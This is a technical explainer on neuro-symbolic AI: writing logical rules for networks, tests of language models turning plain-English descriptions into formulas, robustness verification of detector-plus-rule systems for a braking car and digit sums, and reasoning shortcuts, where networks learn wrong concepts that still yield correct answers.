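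With Vehicle, developers write a property once, in meters. The tool translates it into a training loss, a set of queries for a network verifier, and a statement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into meters. The tool can't verify every property a developer can write, because the verifier accepts only linear constraints. Training with the loss doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the property, so verification is still necessary.

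The translation works because the rescaling is a known formula. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method is not easy to apply to computer vision, where correctness has no clear definition. Vehicle therefore suits the crosswind controller but not the car that must brake for red lights. A logic program at least lets people write the braking rule, though the rule uses a symbol that only the network defines.

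### Too strict and too permissive

A rule is *too strict* if it forbids some valid combinations of symbols, and *too permissive* if it allows some invalid ones. Suppose a car should go forward exactly when the light is green and the road is clear. The symbols `green`, `clear` and `forward` have eight combinations, and four are valid. The table compares some attempts to write this rule. Precision is the share of allowed combinations that are valid, recall is the share of valid combinations that the rule allows, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

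| Rule as written | Valid allowed | Invalid allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward exactly when green and clear | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| if green and clear, then forward | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.73 |
| the correct rule, plus "never forward" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| forward exactly when green or clear | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second rule is too permissive because it allows driving through a red light. The third is so strict that a car following it never moves, yet it has the second-best F1. F1 is calculated from counts of combinations, without weighting them by how much each one matters.

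A semantic probabilistic layer gives forbidden combinations zero probability, so training cannot compensate for a rule that is too strict, though it can compensate for one that is too permissive, as it did on the Warcraft task.

If a program derives exactly one action for every situation, any mistake it makes both excludes the right action and accepts a wrong one. The maze program can accept several moves, so without its penalty it is too permissive but does not exclude the right move.

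### Language models as rule writers

In a study published in October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can write such rules from a description in plain English. Their benchmark has 18 tasks with 9 to 102 variables each, including digit addition, small Sudokus, driving decisions and a severity code for chest X-rays. Eleven models were given a description and a list of the variables and their meanings, and were asked to write a logical formula. The researchers tried five output formats, each with and without an instruction to reason first, and gave the models up to five rounds to correct syntax errors.

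Comparing formulas as text would be useless, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Bortolotti and colleagues instead count the assignments of true and false on which the model's formula and the expert's agree or differ, as in the table above. They count exactly for up to 20 variables and estimate the numbers for larger tasks. These are some of the results for detailed descriptions:

| Model | Mean F1 over ten setups | F1 in its best setup |
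|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 0.991 |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 0.935 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 0.649 |
| gemma3-27b | 0.040 | 0.135 |

The output format made a large difference. Across all models, Python code for a constraint library called CPMpy averaged 0.575, while lists of numbered clauses averaged 0.364. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best setup using the same 18 tasks. But they tested only open-weight models, so stronger proprietary models may do better. On 85 harder scheduling problems and puzzles from another benchmark, gpt-oss-120b averaged only 0.324.

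Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with a semantic probabilistic layer, using formulas from three of the models. gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas were logically equivalent to the expert's. The two smaller models failed on six and seven tasks. With usable formulas, the predictions were mostly about as good as with expert rules, and F1 fell by less than 0.03 on average. Some losses reached 0.09, even with an equivalent formula. Two equivalent formulas can compile to circuits of different shapes, which changes the number of values the network has to learn, so part of the loss isn't caused by wrong rules.

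The worst formula in this test came from qwen3-8b. The task was to describe two images, each containing two colored shapes, under the rule that the images share a pattern of colors or of shapes. The formula allowed only 2% of the 5,265 valid descriptions, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. The drop is probably this small because a prediction gets credit for each correct symbol even if the whole description is wrong.

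Every prediction made with this formula obeyed the expert's rules, because the formula allowed only valid descriptions. A monitor that checks only for violations would not have detected that the system could not give most of the right answers. The error was easier to notice when the researchers used the same formula as a training penalty. The share of predictions that obeyed the expert's rules fell from 66% without the penalty to 42% with it, because the penalty worked against correct training labels.

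Rules that are too permissive can also go unnoticed, because the network may learn from its training data to avoid the invalid combinations they allow. On the Warcraft route task, gpt-oss-120b's formula allowed 75% more combinations than the expert's, but every prediction was still a valid route. The test maps came from the same generator as the training maps, so the network could rely on what it had learned. On unfamiliar maps, the formula would not stop the network from choosing one of the invalid combinations it allows.

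### How much the description already contains

With shorter descriptions, gpt-oss-120b produced 16 usable formulas, of which only nine were equivalent to the expert's, and the average loss in F1 rose to 0.12. One short description defines a cat as an animal with hair, and a dog or horse as an animal with hair and a snout. A dog fits both definitions, although each object may belong to only one class. The detailed version adds that a cat has no snout in the benchmark's list of features. With gpt-oss-120b's formula for the short version, F1 on this task fell by 0.55.

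The shorter descriptions also led to violations. Human experts had written 243 requirements for one task, labelling road users and traffic lights in dashcam video. When the layer enforced gpt-oss-120b's formula, 12% of the predictions broke the experts' rules, and with qwen3-8b's formula, all of them did. The layer enforced both formulas correctly, but the formulas didn't match the experts' rules.

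Much of the specification work therefore goes into the detailed description, which people wrote. For the dashcam task, the description lists dozens of pairs of labels that can't occur together. Two of the researchers wrote the descriptions independently and compared them clause by clause, but they seem to have missed an error. One line requires anything that is pushing an object to be a pedestrian, and a later line forbids the combination of "pedestrian" and "pushing an object". Taken literally, the two lines rule out anyone pushing anything, so a system that enforced both could not report a person pushing a stroller.

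Because the rules are explicit, a reviewer can find this kind of mistake without a network, by using a logic solver to check whether each symbol can be true in at least one valid combination. Tests like this can't find a missing symbol. Bortolotti and colleagues gave the models a complete list of variables, so the study didn't test whether a model would detect a missing one. If neither the list nor the expert's formula includes pedestrians, rules that omit them get a perfect score.

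## Proving properties of the network and the rules together

Correct rules don't guarantee that a network will respond correctly to a new image. If a separate selector network picks the car's action, the car may obey the rules on every test image but break them on another that a person couldn't distinguish from one of those tested. Robustness verification tries to prove that this can't happen for any image within a set distance of a given one. Testing can't do this, because there are infinitely many such images.

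### How verifiers handle an ordinary network

Verifiers usually measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct class, $f_i(x)$ the network's score for class $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest permitted change. The network is robust at $x$ if

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\bigl(f_y(x')-f_i(x')\bigr)>0\quad\text{for every }i\neq y.$$

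The simplest way to look for a proof is *interval bound propagation*. The verifier replaces each pixel value with the interval from $\varepsilon$ below it to $\varepsilon$ above it, then computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the network is robust.

Interval bound propagation is *sound*, meaning that every proof it finds is correct, but *incomplete*, meaning that it can miss properties that hold. For example, suppose a traffic-light classifier has a single input $v$ and scores red as $2v+0.3$ and green as $2v$. Red always scores 0.3 higher than green. But for $v$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval for red is [1.1, 1.5] and the interval for green is [0.8, 1.2]. Because these intervals overlap, the verifier can't prove that red always wins.

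The overlap arises because the verifier does not track that both scores depend on the same $v$. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* calls this the dependency problem and identifies it as the main reason interval arithmetic overestimates, with the intervals widening as layers are added. A tighter method keeps each score as a function of the input, so $2v$ cancels in their difference, leaving 0.3. Splitting the input range also works. With $v$ between 0.4 and 0.5, red gets [1.1, 1.3] and green gets [0.8, 1.0], which do not overlap, and the intervals for the other half do not overlap either.

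An exact solver translates the whole network into constraints and searches for an input that violates the property. Given enough time, it returns either a proof or a counterexample, but it can take extremely long because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof of this had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* and extended the result to very simple networks. The best current verifiers combine both approaches by computing approximate bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

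### Attaching the circuit to the network

Verifiers accept only formulas over a network's inputs and outputs, which rules out a property such as "stop at a stop sign". Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed using a neural network inside the specification to recognize the sign in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The braking car with a separate selector works the same way, since its detector defines `red_light` in the property the selector must satisfy.

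This car's rules involve probabilities, so a logical formula is not enough. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) studied a related case, Markov logic networks, where each rule has a weight instead of being strict. It bounds how much the answer can change when each predictor's output changes by a limited amount, but assumes exact inference is available. *CARE* (2022) replaced exact inference with an approximation that uses another neural network, to handle larger problems.

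Manginas and colleagues instead use ProbLog-style compilation to turn the rules into an arithmetic circuit. The circuit uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are also operations in a neural network. It takes the outputs of the detector and the selector as inputs, so the whole system is a single graph that computes, from pixels, the probability that the rules hold. They export this graph in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and give it to auto_LiRPA, an existing verifier. The verifier needs no special support for logic because it can process the rules as additional network layers.

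Marabou, an exact solver used in several earlier projects, could not process the combined graph because it did not support some of the graph's operations, including the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities.

### Bounds for the braking car

Let $b$, $r$ and $c$ be the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car in front. The rules hold with probability

$$P=b+(1-b)(1-r)(1-c).$$

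Suppose the verifier has shown that, for all permitted changes to an image, $b$ stays in [0.6, 0.9], $r$ in [0.3, 0.4] and $c$ in [0.1, 0.2]. $P$ rises with $b$ and falls with $r$ and $c$. Its minimum is therefore at $b=0.6$, $r=0.4$ and $c=0.2$, and its maximum is at the opposite ends:

$$0.6+0.4\times0.6\times0.8=0.792\qquad\qquad 0.9+0.1\times0.7\times0.9=0.963$$

Plain interval arithmetic works through the formula one operation at a time. The product $(1-b)(1-r)(1-c)$ lies between 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048 and 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. Adding the interval for $b$ gives [0.648, 1.152]. The upper end is above 1, so it can't be a probability. The lower end is too low because it uses $b=0.9$ in the product but $b=0.6$ in the term added to it. If the developer requires $P$ to stay above 0.7, this method can't prove the property, even though it holds.

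There are two easy repairs. The verifier can split the interval for $b$ at 0.75 and treat the halves separately. Or the programmer can compute the probability that the car breaks the rules and subtract it from 1:

$$P=1-(1-b)\bigl(1-(1-r)(1-c)\bigr)$$

Each variable now occurs only once, so interval arithmetic is exact.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Proves $P>0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.792 | 0.963 | yes |
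| plain intervals | 0.648 | 1.152 | no |
| intervals, with $b$ split at 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.058 | yes |
| intervals, rewritten formula | 0.792 | 0.963 | yes |

With exact inference, two equivalent ways of writing the rules always give the same probability. But they can give different bounds, so a proof may succeed with one and fail with the other.

The circuit that Manginas and colleagues show for this example has separate inputs for braking and accelerating. A solver that treats these inputs as unrelated may combine the lowest value of each, 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for accelerating, even though the two probabilities must sum to 1. It then also returns 0.648, even if it handles the circuit exactly. To do better, it needs that requirement as an additional constraint.

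Even 0.792 may be too pessimistic, because there may be no single altered image that brings all three probabilities to their worst values at once. A verifier that tracks how every output depends on the pixels can rule out some combinations of values that no image produces, but interval bound propagation can't.

### Why exact bounds are hard

The formula for $P$ is *multilinear*, meaning that its graph against any one probability is a straight line when the others are fixed. A straight line over an interval has its minimum and maximum at the ends, so the minimum and maximum of $P$ are always at corners, where every probability is at one end of its interval. With $n$ probabilities, there are $2^n$ corners.

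The car example has only eight corners, and searching them is unnecessary because raising a given probability always moves $P$ in the same direction. This isn't true of every rule. If a rule requires exactly one of two facts to be true, raising the probability of one fact can make the rule more or less likely to be satisfied, depending on the probability of the other. Five images of digits have fifty network outputs and more than a quadrillion corners.

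An algorithm might avoid trying them all, but it can't be fast on every problem unless P equals NP. Suppose some facts have the interval [0, 1] and every other fact has a probability of exactly one half. The upper bound then exceeds one half exactly when some choice of true or false for the facts with intervals makes the rules hold in more than half of the combinations of the others. The verifier has to search over these choices and count combinations for each one.

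Before compilation, this makes the problem NP<sup>#P</sup>-hard. The NP part comes from the search, and the #P part comes from the count that each candidate requires. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), states more precisely that a decision version of the core computation is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete, where PP is the class of yes-or-no questions about such counts.

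Compilation does the counting in advance, but the search over corners remains, so computing exact bounds is still NP-hard for every image. Both results assume that the verifier already has intervals for the network's outputs, and finding the tightest such intervals is also hard.

### Digit sums

Manginas and colleagues tested their method on sums of two to six digit images, using the digit recognizer with 98% accuracy. They compared two ways of computing bounds:

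- The *interval method* uses interval bound propagation for the network and the circuit.
- The *hybrid method* uses interval bound propagation for the network and then an optimization solver to find exact bounds for the circuit.

The table gives the share of test cases that each method verified at $\varepsilon=0.001$. The last column estimates what that share would be if the rules of addition caused no loss. Since 90.6% of pairs were verified, about 95.2% of single digits must be verifiable, and the share for longer sums follows by multiplication.

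| Digits | Interval method | Hybrid method | Estimate from single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 78.1% |

The estimate is close to the hybrid results, so nearly all of the decline comes from the digit recognizer. A sum with more digits is harder to verify because the recognizer can fail on any of them. Some failures occur even when the images are unaltered, since a recognizer with 98% accuracy reads five digits correctly only about 90% of the time.

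Using intervals for the circuit as well loses only 1.6 percentage points with five digits, and it is much faster. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the hybrid method verified no five-digit cases in 72 hours, although its solver could use up to 1,024 threads. The interval method finished every experiment on one thread. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit recognizer alone.

### Dashcam frames

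The driving experiment used 22 dashcam videos from ROAD-R, the dataset for which experts wrote the 243 requirements. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 whose labels fit the rules, with the car either moving with no red light or stopped car ahead, or standing still with at least one of them ahead. Each frame is 240 × 320 pixels in three colors, which makes 230,400 numbers. They trained two six-layer networks on 80% of the frames, a detector with 97.2% accuracy and a selector with 96.3%, and verified the system on the rest.

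A frame counts as verified if $P$ stays above 0.5 for every permitted change. The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. The second column of the table assumes they run from 0 to 1, as is common for network inputs, so one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

| Largest change $\varepsilon$ | In brightness steps | Frames verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
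| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% |

Even the largest change is about a quarter of one brightness step, and it would be smaller still if the pixels ran from −1 to 1 or were divided by their typical variation. An 8-bit image file can't store changes this small, so the only 8-bit image of the same size within the permitted distance of a frame is the frame itself. The proofs therefore cover infinitely many inputs in theory, but they don't cover rain, glare, a sticker on a traffic light, or even a change of one step in one pixel.

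The 0% in the last row means that the bounds were too loose to prove that such a change can't make the system break its rules. It doesn't show that one can. The intervals widen inside the two networks, which weren't trained to keep them narrow. The circuit again contributes little, since the hybrid method gave nearly identical results. Speed wasn't a problem, as each frame took less than a tenth of a second at every $\varepsilon$.

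### What a verified frame guarantees

For a verified frame, no change within the limit brings the probability that the rules hold down to 0.5. This is a weaker result than it may seem. Suppose the detector outputs 0.6 for a red light and 0 for a car in front, and the selector outputs 0.4 for braking. Then

$$P=0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64,$$

which is above the limit. But the most probable concept is a red light and the most probable action is to accelerate, so the car breaks its rule in full agreement with a successful proof.

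Raising the limit to 0.75 closes this gap. If the selector gives accelerating a probability above one half and the detector does the same for a hazard, the forbidden combination has a probability above 0.25, so $P$ is below 0.75. A proof that $P$ stays above 0.75 therefore rules out this combination in the system's most likely outputs. In the interval example, the exact lower bound of 0.792 would be high enough, but the plain bound of 0.648 would not.

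A bound on $P$ cannot show that the car brakes at red lights, because a car that fails to detect the light and accelerates still obeys its rules. If the networks output 0.01 for both hazards and for braking, $P$ is about 0.98. The property compares the two networks' outputs and does not use the frame's labels.

With those labels, a developer could attempt a more useful proof, that the selector outputs `brake` for every permitted change to a frame showing a red light. This is ordinary robustness verification of a single network, without rules or a circuit, and it shows directly that the car brakes in that scene and close variations of it. The combined property needs no labels, however, so a developer can check it on any number of new frames. This check can reveal disagreements between the detector and the selector, but not errors that both networks share.

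If the program derives the action from the concepts, the rules hold by construction and need no proof. The circuit then computes the probability of `brake`, and the verifier can check that it stays above one half on frames with a red light. It is simpler to round the concepts and run ordinary code. If the verifier shows that the probability of a red light stays above one half, the concept rounds to true across the entire neighborhood, and three lines of Python will output `brake` each time. If the interval for a concept's probability includes one half, the developer can run the code with the concept set to true and then to false to see whether the action changes.

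Manginas and colleagues trained all of their networks with concept labels, so their experiments don't favor a differentiable program over such code. The results show that a compiled circuit is useful for verification, whether or not the network was trained through it.

### How far verification reaches for ordinary networks

Verification has progressed much further for networks that researchers train to be verifiable. In *certified training*, the training loss includes the worst case that the interval bounds allow, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. Oddly, training with these crude bounds works better than training with tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimize.

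Melis and colleagues combine interval bounds with training the network to imitate a second network that has learned to resist attacks. They report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably still does after any permitted change.

| Images | Largest change $\varepsilon$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 94.0% |
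| CIFAR-10, small color photographs | 2/255 | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.8% |

On digits, the verified share is higher than in the addition experiment, even though the change of 0.1 is a hundred times as large as the 0.001 used there. If a developer fed such a recognizer's answers into ordinary addition code, every digit would be verified in about 93% of sums of five digits (0.985 to the fifth power), compared with the 76.7% above. Manginas and colleagues suggest certified training for handling larger changes. The guarantees weaken quickly on harder images such as the photographs, which have only 3,072 numbers each, compared with 230,400 for a dashcam frame.

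The yearly competition for verifiers indicates how large a network researchers now try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,618 tasks. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, and its 18 tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Another set of tasks uses small vision transformers and allows changes of 1/255, about four times the size at which no dashcam frame could be verified. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

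Attaching a formula to a network is also common in this competition. In one set of tasks, a network predicts settings for a power grid. Its designers added a second part that calculates how far the prediction violates the physical constraints, because the competition's specification language couldn't express those constraints. A version of the language released in 2026 supports nonlinear arithmetic and properties that involve several networks, so a developer should be able to write the car's condition on $P$ as a specification instead of building it into the graph.

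Some of the tasks go beyond tiny changes to a given photograph. In one, a generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The input consists of the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so a single proof covers many visibly different images. But the meaning of "a car 20 meters ahead" again depends on a trained network, because the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator draws unrealistic cars, the proof is irrelevant to real ones.

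The strongest guarantees concern networks whose inputs are a few measurements. For the crosswind controller, Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three parts:

- The car stays on the road with any controller that satisfies the condition in meters.
- Any network that satisfies the rescaled condition also satisfies the one in meters.
- The trained network satisfies the rescaled condition.

Together, these prove that the car never leaves the road as long as gusts and sensor errors stay within the stated limits. The proof covers every permitted sensor reading and a drive of any length, whereas verifying a dashcam frame covers only one moment. The proof is possible because the controller needs only two numbers and the car's motion follows simple equations.

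Other researchers change the network itself. *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) studies networks built from logic gates instead of multiplications. It encodes robustness as a logical formula for a standard solver and aims for *global* robustness, which isn't limited to inputs near given images. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios et al., 2026) presents a network that yields a valid logic circuit for any values of its weights, but tests it only on completing truth tables. The gates in these networks follow exact rules, but they have no names like `red_light`, so a reader can't tell what they stand for.

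Every one of these proofs also relies on the verifier's software being correct. The competition gives ten points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The developers of vibecheck, the second-place tool, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers treat numbers as exact reals while the deployed network computes with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues note that the verdict on inputs very close to a decision boundary can depend on such details.

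## Reasoning shortcuts: correct answers from wrong concepts

A *reasoning shortcut* is a set of learned concepts that always leads to the correct answer even though the concepts don't match their names. The braking car example shows why training on final answers alone can't rule out such shortcuts.

### Red lights and cars trade places

Take the car whose program derives the action from `red_light` and `car_in_front`. Suppose its extractor has learned the two concepts the wrong way round:

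| Actual scene | Extractor's output | Action |
|---|---|---|
| empty road | neither | accelerate |
| red light only | `car_in_front` | brake |
| car in front only | `red_light` | brake |
| both | both | brake |

The action is right in every row. Either hazard is enough for braking, so the program gives the same result when the two symbols are swapped. This also holds when the outputs are uncertain. If a correct extractor outputs 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the swapped one outputs 0.8 and 0.6, and `brake` has probability 0.92 either way. The training loss depends only on that probability, so it is identical for the two extractors on every possible image. More training on labeled actions therefore can't correct the swap, and testing the actions can't reveal it.

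One new rule is enough to expose it. Suppose a developer wants the car to sound its horn at a car stopped in front:

```
horn :- car_in_front.
```

With the swapped extractor, the car honks at red lights on an empty road and stays silent behind a stopped car. The developer could reread all the rules without finding the fault, because the rules are correct.

### Shortcuts as unintended optima

The standard analysis comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Let $g$ be the true concept values in a scene, and let $\beta(c)$ be the answer that the program derives from concept values $c$. If the extractor is always certain and treats all images of the same kind of scene alike, it amounts to a map $\alpha$ from true concept values to predicted ones. The map is a reasoning shortcut if

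$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data,}\qquad\text{but}\qquad \alpha(g)\neq g\ \text{ for some } g.$$

For the swap, $\alpha$ turns (red light, no car) into (no red light, car) and vice versa. A shortcut like this already has the best possible training score, whereas an extractor that misses red lights in fog sometimes produces the wrong action, so more training images of fog can improve it.

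Marconato and colleagues count the maps that reach this score. If $\mathcal A$ is the set of maps the network can represent, and $G$ is the set of concept combinations in the training data, the number is

$$\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal A}\mathbb 1\bigl[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for all } g\in G\bigr].$$

One of these maps is correct, and the others are shortcuts. The theorem assumes that an image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine a single answer.

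Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a simpler formula for the case where the data cover every combination and the network can represent every map. For each true combination, the extractor may output any combination that leads to the same answer. If $n_y$ combinations lead to answer $y$, each of them has $n_y$ possible outputs, so the total is

$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}.$$

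In the braking example, one combination leads to `accelerate` and three lead to `brake`, which gives $1^1\times3^3=27$ maps. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swap and a map that outputs "red light, no car" for every hazard.

The count is also useful when extractors are uncertain. For probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, any mixture of optimal maps also achieves the best score, provided the network can represent it, and under the same assumptions every optimum is such a mixture. A count of exactly one therefore rules out all shortcuts, including uncertain ones.

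### What changes the count

The formula depends on the rules (through $\beta$), the data (through $G$) and the network's structure (through $\mathcal A$). The training objective also matters because it determines which maps are optimal. The next table applies the formula to the braking car, changing one or two factors at a time.

| Training setup | Optimal maps | Is the swap among them? |
|---|---|---|
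| all four kinds of scene, unrestricted network | 27 | yes |
| *Rules:* the labels also include the horn | 4 | no |
| *Data:* no image shows both hazards | 36 | yes |
| *Data:* the hazards only ever appear together | 48 | yes |
| *Objective:* different scenes must get different concepts | 6 | yes |
| *Objective:* concept labels for scenes with only a red light | 9 | no |
| *Structure:* each detector can see only its own kind of object | 1 | no |
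| *Structure and data:* the same detectors, hazards only together | 3 | no |

Training on the horn helps because the horn depends on only one of the concepts. But when a stopped car is ahead, the right response is to brake and honk whatever the extractor outputs for the light, so the labels don't determine `red_light` in those scenes.

Adding rules had the same effect in experiments with digits. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums are 1, 2 and 4, which the network can also get by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. With sums as the only labels, the F1 score for the digits was zero. When the same networks had to predict both the sum and the product, the score was above 98%, because only the correct reading gives both.

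The fifth row of the table shows a *reconstruction* penalty, which requires a second network to rebuild the input from the concepts. This rules out maps that merge different scenes, but not the swap, which still gives each kind of scene its own combination of concepts.

The last two rows show how structure and data interact. If one detector sees only the traffic light and the other only the road ahead, `red_light` can't respond to a car, and only the correct map fits all four kinds of scene. But if the training data has a car waiting at every red light and nowhere else, one detector is enough to get every action right. In one of the three optimal maps, the car detector never fires. A system that learned this map would brake correctly throughout training but later accelerate toward a broken-down car on an open road.

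### Three bits and their parity

To see whether training actually finds shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues used a task with three bits as its true concepts. The label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Four of the eight combinations have each parity, so the number of optimal maps is

$$4^4\times4^4=65{,}536.$$

Even with perfect reconstruction, 4! × 4! = 576 remain.

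The experiment removed every difficulty except the shortcuts. The network received the three true bits as input, so it only had to copy them. The training data covered all eight combinations without errors. Marconato and colleagues tested three systems: DeepProbLog, a network with the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which train through fuzzy logic. They trained each one repeatedly until they had 30 runs with nearly optimal scores, then checked what the concepts in those runs meant. They did the same for digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, using a network that processed both images together.

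| Runs that learned a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all bits processed together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, each bit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, both images processed together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Addition, each image processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate processing works here because the same function reads every bit or digit. Two images of a 3 must add up to 6, so the network has to read each one as a 3. In the parity task, three zeros have parity 0, so the network can't read a 0 as a 1.

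This argument fails for two bits instead of three. Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 leaves the parity of two bits unchanged. Two programs that look almost the same can therefore differ in whether they uniquely determine the concepts.

The number of optimal maps alone isn't enough to predict how likely a shortcut is, because training evidently reaches some maps more often than others. For addition with both images processed together, more than $10^{78}$ maps are optimal, yet about one in six runs with the semantic loss avoided the shortcuts.

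### Why perfect data and correct rules are not enough

In ordinary supervised learning, clean and complete data would be enough to learn these concepts, because training compares the network's output directly with the correct one. With output supervision, training compares only the program's output with the label, and the program discards information. Three combinations of concepts lead to `brake`, so the label can't distinguish them, however many braking images the data contain.

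It may also be impossible to improve the rules. The braking rules are already correct and complete for deciding when to brake. A developer can add rules about something else, such as the horn, but they can affect training only if there are matching labels. The survey notes that nobody can meaningfully edit the rule for addition without changing what addition means.

The choice of inference method matters only when the extractor is uncertain. If the extractor uses a shortcut and assigns all the probability to one combination of concepts, exact inference returns the answer that ordinary logic would, with probability 1. Top-k inference returns the same answer, because one proof already has probability 1. The semantic loss is zero and a fuzzy system computes full satisfaction, so all of these methods give the shortcut a perfect score.

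Exact inference can push the network toward certainty. If the extractor outputs 0.5 for each hazard at a red light, DeepProbLog treats the two outputs as independent and gives `brake` a probability of 0.75. The extractor can raise this to 1 by outputting 1 for either hazard, including the wrong one. High confidence in a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is correct.

A harder version of digit addition shows how much more accurate a system's answers can be than its concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and no pair mixed even and odd digits. The systems processed each digit separately, which had prevented every shortcut when all pairs were available.

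| System | F1 for the sums | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Semantic loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |

DeepProbLog's score for the sums shows that it hadn't fully solved even the training task, so its result mixes a shortcut with ordinary errors. The other two were almost perfect on the sums and wrong about nearly every digit. The even pairs explain how this is possible. They are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, and this reading satisfies all four:

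| Digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The four sums tie the digits together, so misreading one forces the network to misread all five.

### Twenty-one concepts on the road

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam frames with labels for four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Its 21 concepts include a green light, a person and a solid line on the left. Many of them are interchangeable under the rules. For example, a green light, traffic to follow or a clear road can each justify moving forward, so seven combinations of these three concepts lead to the same action. Marconato and colleagues calculate that the number of optimal maps for the whole task has about 900 digits.

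The dataset has labels for the concepts too, which made it possible to measure them and to train comparison systems.

| System | F1 for the actions | F1 for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepProbLog, action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then the rules | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| Neural network with concept labels and no rules | 70.8% | 62.1% |

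The first system scores best on actions and by far the worst on concepts. A developer who compared the four systems on driving actions alone would choose it. For some actions, it assigned the same combination of concepts to every scene, regardless of what the scene contained.

These scores reflect ordinary recognition errors as well as shortcuts, since no system came close to a perfect score for the actions. But the third system uses the same rules and scores about 21 points higher on the concepts, so the images contain much more information about the concepts than the first system's predictions reflect.

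Some concept labels are also poor. In many frames with a left turn, annotators marked the concepts that would justify the turn as absent. An extractor that reproduces those labels can't derive the correct action, which may partly explain why the action score drops when training includes the labels.

### Reusing the concepts

Concepts that give correct answers on one task can fail when a developer reuses them for another. Marconato and colleagues studied this in continual learning, where a system learns several tasks in sequence. They trained DeepProbLog first on the four even sums above and then on all sums of two odd digits. The second task determines the values of the odd digits because it includes each one added to itself, but the even digits stay undetermined. During the second task, they replayed some examples from the first to keep the system from forgetting it.

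They then tested the system on combinations absent from training, such as an even digit plus an odd one. Without concept labels, accuracy was about 10%. If the network reads even digits as in the table above and odd digits correctly, every such sum is off by 5. The program still adds correctly, and all ten digits appeared in training.

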